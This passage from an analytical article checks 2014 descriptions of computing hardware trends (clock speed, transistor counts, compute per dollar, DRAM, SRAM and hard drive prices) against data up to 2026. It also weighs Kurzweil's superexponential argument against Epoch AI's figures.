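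Their other source was Passmark, which runs its own benchmark and lists the GPUs with the best scores per dollar. The researchers recovered old copies of the list from an internet archive. They tracked the 95th percentile of scores per dollar, because the top value was more likely to be an error, and found that it doubled every 3.7 years and grew tenfold about every 12 years.

Both sets have weaknesses. Theoretical peak performance comes from a chip's specifications and is higher than what the chip achieves in use, though this should not affect the trend if the gap stays constant. The Passmark prices date from the day the archive copied the page, so the list may include old GPUs at a discount. The researchers also acknowledged that they had found many mistakes by investigating unbelievable results, so any that remained probably made the results look believable. Grace was also puzzled that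 many of the new prices were lower than the old trend predicted, even though the new trend was slower. She suspected bad conversions between measures or an unrecorded burst of faster growth, but still thought the slowdown was probably real.

AI Impacts saw no particular sign of slowing between 2011 and 2017. On these figures, price-performance was still growing exponentially, but a tenfold improvement took about 12 years instead of 4. A forecaster who checked only whether the trend was still exponential would have missed that the wait had tripled.

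Grace's prices from April 2015 show how this affects a forecast. She estimated the hourly cost of running a computer as powerful as a human brain, using several estimates of the brain's computing power, and asked when that cost would fall to $100, the hourly pay of an expensive worker. The top row of the table uses Kurzweil's estimate, and the lower three use Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for emulating a brain in increasing detail. The last column applies the slower rate to the same prices.

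| Brain's computing power (FLOPS) | Cost per hour in 2015 | Tenfold falls needed | Year at one per 4 years | Year at one per 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 1 | 2019 | 2027 |
| 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | 3 | 2027 | 2051 |
| 10²² | $1 billion | 7 | 2043 | 2099 |
| 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | 10 | 2055 | 2135 |

The slower rate also makes disagreement about the brain's computing power matter more. The lowest and highest estimates in the table are nine orders of magnitude apart, a range that would take 36 years to cover at the old rate and 108 at the new one. Moravec's estimate was lower still, at about 3 × 10¹³ FLOPS, and implied a cost of only $3 an hour in 2015. Grace remarked that if he was right, and if hardware mattered far more than software, the robot revolution would already have begun.

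In December 2017 the blogger behind Bayesian Investor used both rates, estimating that hardware prices fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years and calling the slower end more realistic. He allowed for up to four more tenfold falls after 2015 before human-equivalent hardware became affordable. At 12 years each, that gave him a rough upper limit of 2063, though at 4 years each the falls would have ended in 2031.

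## What the six measures did after 2014

In 2017 Bayesian Investor assumed a tenfold gain every 4 to 12 years, which fits most later data on AI chips. Memory has improved much more slowly. In August 2026 a gigabyte of DRAM cost more at retail than in the month MIRI published the 2014 report.

### Clock speed and transistors per chip

Intel's i7 chips of 2014 peaked at 3.9 gigahertz. Ten years later its fastest desktop chip, the Core i9-14900KS, could boost to 6.2 gigahertz, though its base speed was only 3.2. The peak had risen by 4.7% a year, a rate that would double it in about 15 years. Heat was still the obstacle, as the new chip could draw 253 watts, almost twice the limit for air cooling given by the National Research Council's committee. Intel's next flagship, later in 2024, peaked at only 5.7 gigahertz. Muehlhauser and Rieber were right that exponential growth in clock speed had ended.

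Transistor counts kept growing, partly because manufacturers began to sell several pieces of silicon, or dies, as one processor. Nvidia's largest GPU in May 2014 had 7.1 billion transistors on one die. Its Blackwell GPU of 2024 has 208 billion on two dies, about 29 times as many. The second die accounts for a factor of 2, larger dies for a factor of about 1.4, and denser transistors for the remaining factor of about 10. The count per processor therefore doubled every two years, as Moore's law predicts, but density doubled only about every three years.

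Nvidia can't repeat the gain from larger dies, because the machines that print chips cannot expose an area much bigger than the roughly 800 square millimetres of a Blackwell die at once. Its Rubin GPU of 2026 again uses two large dies and has 336 billion transistors. The transistor count per package can fairly be called "still exponential", but that phrase would overstate the growth in transistor density.

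### Computations per dollar

The newest figures for AI chips come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on trends in AI. For each quarter, it divided the total performance of the AI chips sold by what buyers spent on them, in 2025 dollars. It measured performance as peak operations per second multiplied by the bits in each number, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts half as much as one on 16-bit numbers.

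By this measure, a dollar bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's fitted trend is 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36–66%), and its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, still gives that rate. Performance per dollar grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. The growth rate calculated from only the first and last quarters is about 40% a year.

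Other choices of hardware, number format and price produce very different results. In an earlier study of 470 GPUs, Epoch AI counted only operations on 32-bit numbers. The table shows that study's results beside the newer ones.

| What a dollar buys | Period | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit operations, all 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.5 years |
| 32-bit operations, GPUs common in AI research | 2006–2021 | 40% | 2.1 years |
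| 32-bit operations, best-value GPU each month | 2006–2021 | 26% | 3 years |
| Bit-operations, all AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| 32-bit operations, Nvidia's P100 and GB300 | 2016–2025 | about 4% | about 20 years |
| Rented time on GPUs released in 2020–2023 | 2024–2026 | −8% | None |

The average for all 470 GPUs implies a tenfold gain in about 8 years, compared with the 12 years AI Impacts found in 2017. Epoch AI suspected that the GPUs common in AI research improved faster partly because laboratories had started buying better ones.

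The measured improvement from the P100 to the GB300 depends heavily on the number format. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did and performs about 200 times as well, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance, which is again an increase of 49% a year. But according to Epoch AI's hardware data, the GB300 performs 8 × 10¹³ ordinary 32-bit operations per second. The P100 performed about 10¹³, so in 32-bit arithmetic a dollar spent on the GB300 buys only about 1.4 times as much performance as a dollar spent on the P100 nine years earlier.

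Most of the difference comes from tensor cores, circuits that only multiply matrices, usually of low-precision numbers. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that switching from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit on tensor cores made chips about ten times faster. AI programs get most of this benefit because they consist largely of matrix multiplications, while other kinds of software may get none.

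All of these purchase prices predate 2026, when renting became more expensive. Nvidia's H100 GPU does the same amount of arithmetic per hour every year, so when the rent rises, a dollar buys fewer computations. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly price on one-year contracts rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, so a dollar rented 28% less computing time. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) gives median on-demand prices at 75 providers. For GPUs released between 2020 and 2023, the median rose from $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. For newer GPUs it rose from $2.12 to $5.45, though some of that may reflect changes in which chips the providers listed.

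The description "still exponential" held up well for buyers of AI chips. Epoch AI gives a doubling time of 1.6 years for Muehlhauser and Rieber's long-run data, and the latest figure for AI chips is 1.7 years. The description held up less well for CPUs, which seem to be all that the 2014 data covered. Coyle and Hampton found slower progress in CPUs from the mid-2010s.

### DRAM capacity per dollar

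The fall in DRAM prices did slow. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* uses two datasets, one of which goes back to 1957. Over the long run, the inflation-adjusted price fell by 36% a year in one dataset and 33% in the other, but from 2010 to the end of the data in 2018 and 2019, it fell by only 15% and 12% a year. At those slower rates, a tenfold drop in price takes 14 to 18 years instead of 5 or 6.

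The retail price of DRAM also swung widely. DigiPen's *Cost Comparisons*, a course page at an American college, lists rough prices from 2007 to 2022, including one from the date of the 2014 report. DRAM cost about $10 per gigabyte that day. It fell to $4 in May 2016, rose to $12.50 in April 2018 and was down to $3.15 by September 2022. Capacity per dollar grew by 15% a year on average between 2014 and 2022.

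Then demand from AI data centres sent prices up sharply. In August 2026 Tom's Hardware found no 32-gigabyte set of DDR5, the current generation of DRAM, for less than $379, or about $12 per gigabyte. One set that had once sold for $100 cost $599.99. At $12 per gigabyte, a dollar bought about a sixth less memory than in May 2014, before adjusting for inflation.

The price of DDR4, the previous generation, rose even more steeply. PC Gamer's *RAM spot prices are down by 5%* reports that the price of a 2-gigabyte DDR4 chip for immediate delivery rose from about $3.20 in March 2025 to $74.10 in April 2026. Contract prices, which large buyers negotiate, were lower but still climbing in the autumn. Rojas (2026), in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*, reports that the contract price of a 1-gigabyte DDR4 chip had risen for 19 months in a row.

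These increases came largely from a shift in production to memory for AI processors, and had little to do with the manufacturing difficulties that Hennessy and Patterson had described. These processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips placed beside the processor. Rojas cites a Micron executive's estimate that a gigabyte of HBM takes up about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. When Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron moved production to HBM, they had much less capacity left for everything else. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that DRAM revenue rose by 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 while shipments grew by only about 4%. If both figures are right, the average price rose about 4.5-fold.

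TechSpot reported in August that memory prices were back at 2007 levels, citing charts by the computer scientist Daniel Lemire. The comparison depends on which memory price is used. DigiPen's list has DRAM at $70 per gigabyte in November 2007 and $20 the following April. The spot price of DDR4 in April 2026, about $37 per gigabyte, falls between the two, but the cheapest retail DDR5 was closer to 2011 prices.

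The market research firm TrendForce predicted that DRAM prices would rise 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), with smaller rises in 2027. Compounded, the 2027 forecasts would raise prices by 8–31% over that year. Rojas cites Deloitte's view that little new factory capacity will open before 2029 or 2030.

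The description "a slowing trend" was therefore correct, though more cautious than necessary. But the slow growth of the 2010s and the price rises of 2025 and 2026 have different causes. If production catches up with demand, DRAM could return to improving by around 15% a year, still far below its old rate.

### SRAM capacity per dollar

There is less evidence for SRAM because little of it is priced separately. The best substitute for price is the size of the cell that stores one bit. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced processors, reduced its smallest SRAM cell from 0.027 square micrometres in its 7-nanometre process of 2018 to 0.021 in its 5-nanometre process of 2020. The cell was still 0.021 in the main version of the 3-nanometre process in 2023, although logic circuits became much denser in the same step.

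An SRAM cell normally has six transistors. Four form a loop that holds the bit, and two connect the loop to the wires for reading and writing. The transistors have to match closely, or the bit may flip when the processor reads it. Tiny random differences between them matter more as they shrink, so engineers have to leave a margin for error. Designers of logic circuits can save space by building each transistor from fewer fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry the current. The smallest SRAM cells already had one fin per transistor, so they could not be shrunk this way. TSMC's 2-nanometre process, which replaces the fins with stacked sheets, raised SRAM density again, but only by a little over a tenth.

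The price of SRAM depends on more than cell size. If a wafer made with a newer process costs 25% more and the cells stay the same size, each bit costs about 25% more to make. Chipmakers can avoid some of this cost by making SRAM separately. AMD, for example, sells processors with an extra layer of SRAM made with an older process than the cores beneath it. The price customers pay per bit also depends on competition and on the price of the whole processor. Muehlhauser and Rieber's warning about SRAM looks right judging by cell sizes, but nobody can check it properly against prices.

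### Hard drive capacity per dollar

Muehlhauser and Rieber blamed floods for interrupting the fall in hard drive prices. Later prices provide a test of this explanation, because if the floods were the whole cause, prices should have resumed falling at roughly the old rate once the factories recovered.

Hard drive capacity per dollar did not return to its earlier growth rate after 2014. In DigiPen's list, a gigabyte of hard drive storage cost $0.20 in November 2007 and $0.045 in April 2011, six months before the floods, so capacity per dollar grew by about 56% a year. The price was $0.045 again in May 2014 and fell to $0.019 by September 2022, a growth rate of only 11% a year. If the old rate had resumed in 2014, a gigabyte would have cost about a tenth of a cent in 2022, some 17 times less than it did. These are one college's rounded figures, and they fluctuate (the price was $0.025 in May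 2016 and $0.04 the following January), but rounding cannot explain a gap that large.

Storage density explains the slow growth much better. Seagate's 8-terabyte drive from 2014 had six platters, the spinning disks that hold the data, with about 1.3 terabytes on each. Its 36-terabyte drive from 2025 had ten platters with 3.6 terabytes on each. Capacity per platter grew by about 10% a year, close to the growth in capacity per dollar. The rest of the increase in drive capacity came from adding platters, which cost money.

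The floods explain the sudden jump in prices in late 2011. By 2015, AI Impacts suspected in *Costs of information storage* that the floods did not fully explain the lack of progress after 2011, which looked like part of a longer flattening. In DigiPen's list, however, prices were still falling quickly in early 2011, so the floods may have hidden the start of a slowdown that would have come anyway.

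The slow gains up to 2022 may not have lasted either. TechSpot reported that the shortage of flash memory, which solid-state drives use, had also raised the price of external storage by August 2026. Muehlhauser and Rieber correctly reported a break in the hard drive trend, but the break lasted much longer than "at least for now" suggests, and the floods were not the main reason for it.

The next table lists the figures. Memory and hard drive prices are not adjusted for inflation, and their yearly changes are changes in capacity per dollar.

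| Measure | Start | Latest | Yearly change | Source | Did the 2014 description hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak clock speed | 3.9 GHz (2014) | 6.2 GHz (2024) | +4.7% | Sperling, Intel | Yes |
| Transistors per package | 7.1 billion (2014) | 336 billion (2026) | +38% | Nvidia | Yes, with help from larger packages |
| Bit-operations per second per dollar | 5.6 × 10¹¹ (2023) | 1.4 × 10¹² (2025) | +49% (fitted) | Epoch AI | Yes for AI chips, less so for CPUs |
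| DRAM price per gigabyte | $10 (2014) | About $12 (August 2026) | −1.5% | DigiPen, Tom's Hardware | Yes, and it got worse |
| Area of an SRAM cell | 0.027 μm² (2018) | 0.021 μm² (2023) | −5% | TSMC | Probably, but prices are lacking |
| Hard drive price per gigabyte | $0.045 (2014) | $0.019 (2022) | +11% | DigiPen | The slowdown did, the explanation did not |

### Whether new technologies restore the curve

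Kurzweil explained slowdowns like these by arguing that any single technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. By then a successor is ready to replace it. Computing had already moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, and the long-run curve had continued through every change.

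*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 LessWrong post, applies this argument to recent GPU data. The post argues that studies finding doubling times of two or three years look at one technology as it matures. It fits a superexponential curve to Kurzweil's chart of the twentieth century and adds a GPU from 2023, which falls close to the curve. The curve's doubling time was 0.93 years in 2023 and shrinking. On this curve, a dollar would buy roughly 1,000 times as much computing by 2030, compared with about 10 times on an ordinary exponential trend.

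Epoch AI's data now allow a partial check. Performance per dollar rose by a factor of about 2.5 between early 2023 and the end of 2025, in line with the ordinary trend. Even a constant doubling time of 0.93 years would have multiplied it by nearly 8. After 2025, it would have to double about every six months to reach a thousandfold gain by 2030.

By Epoch AI's prices, Google's TPU v6e, a chip designed for AI, offered about seven times as much performance per dollar at the end of 2025 as the H100 did in early 2023, close to what the curve requires. Much of that gap is Nvidia's profit, because Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and the H100 at what Nvidia charges its customers.

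Commenters on the post raised other objections. The author conceded to one commenter that he had fitted the curve by eye. Another, a former chip designer, used the Wikipedia table that AI Impacts had distrusted to show that progress had slowed rather than accelerated, with successive hundredfold improvements taking 6, 9 and 11 years. A third brought up the physical limits on shrinking transistors. The author replied that prices can fall even if chips don't get much faster, and he expected growing demand for AI to bring them down. So far demand has instead raised the price of renting a GPU.

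Kurzweil's argument has some support. As progress in CPUs slowed, AI developers moved to GPUs and then to GPUs with tensor cores, and performance per dollar kept growing at close to its old average rate, as one would expect if successors take over from ageing technologies. But the successors have sustained an exponential trend in only one kind of computing, and there is no sign yet of the superexponential trend.

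The argument also works only for measures broad enough to include the successor technology. Multicore chips gave programmers another way to get more performance, but they did not raise clock speed. HBM moves data much faster than ordinary DRAM but costs more per gigabyte. TrendForce's forecast, reported by EconoTimes, implies a price of $24 to $44 per gigabyte for the newest version of HBM in 2027.

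The price gap between hard drives and their obvious successor, solid-state drives, has narrowed. In DigiPen's list, a gigabyte on a solid-state drive cost 11 times as much as on a hard drive in May 2014 and about 5 times as much in September 2022. Solid-state prices fell by about 18% a year over those eight years, much faster than hard drive prices did but only half as fast as hard drive prices had fallen before the floods. Flash prices then rose by 50–100% during the shortage, according to TechSpot.
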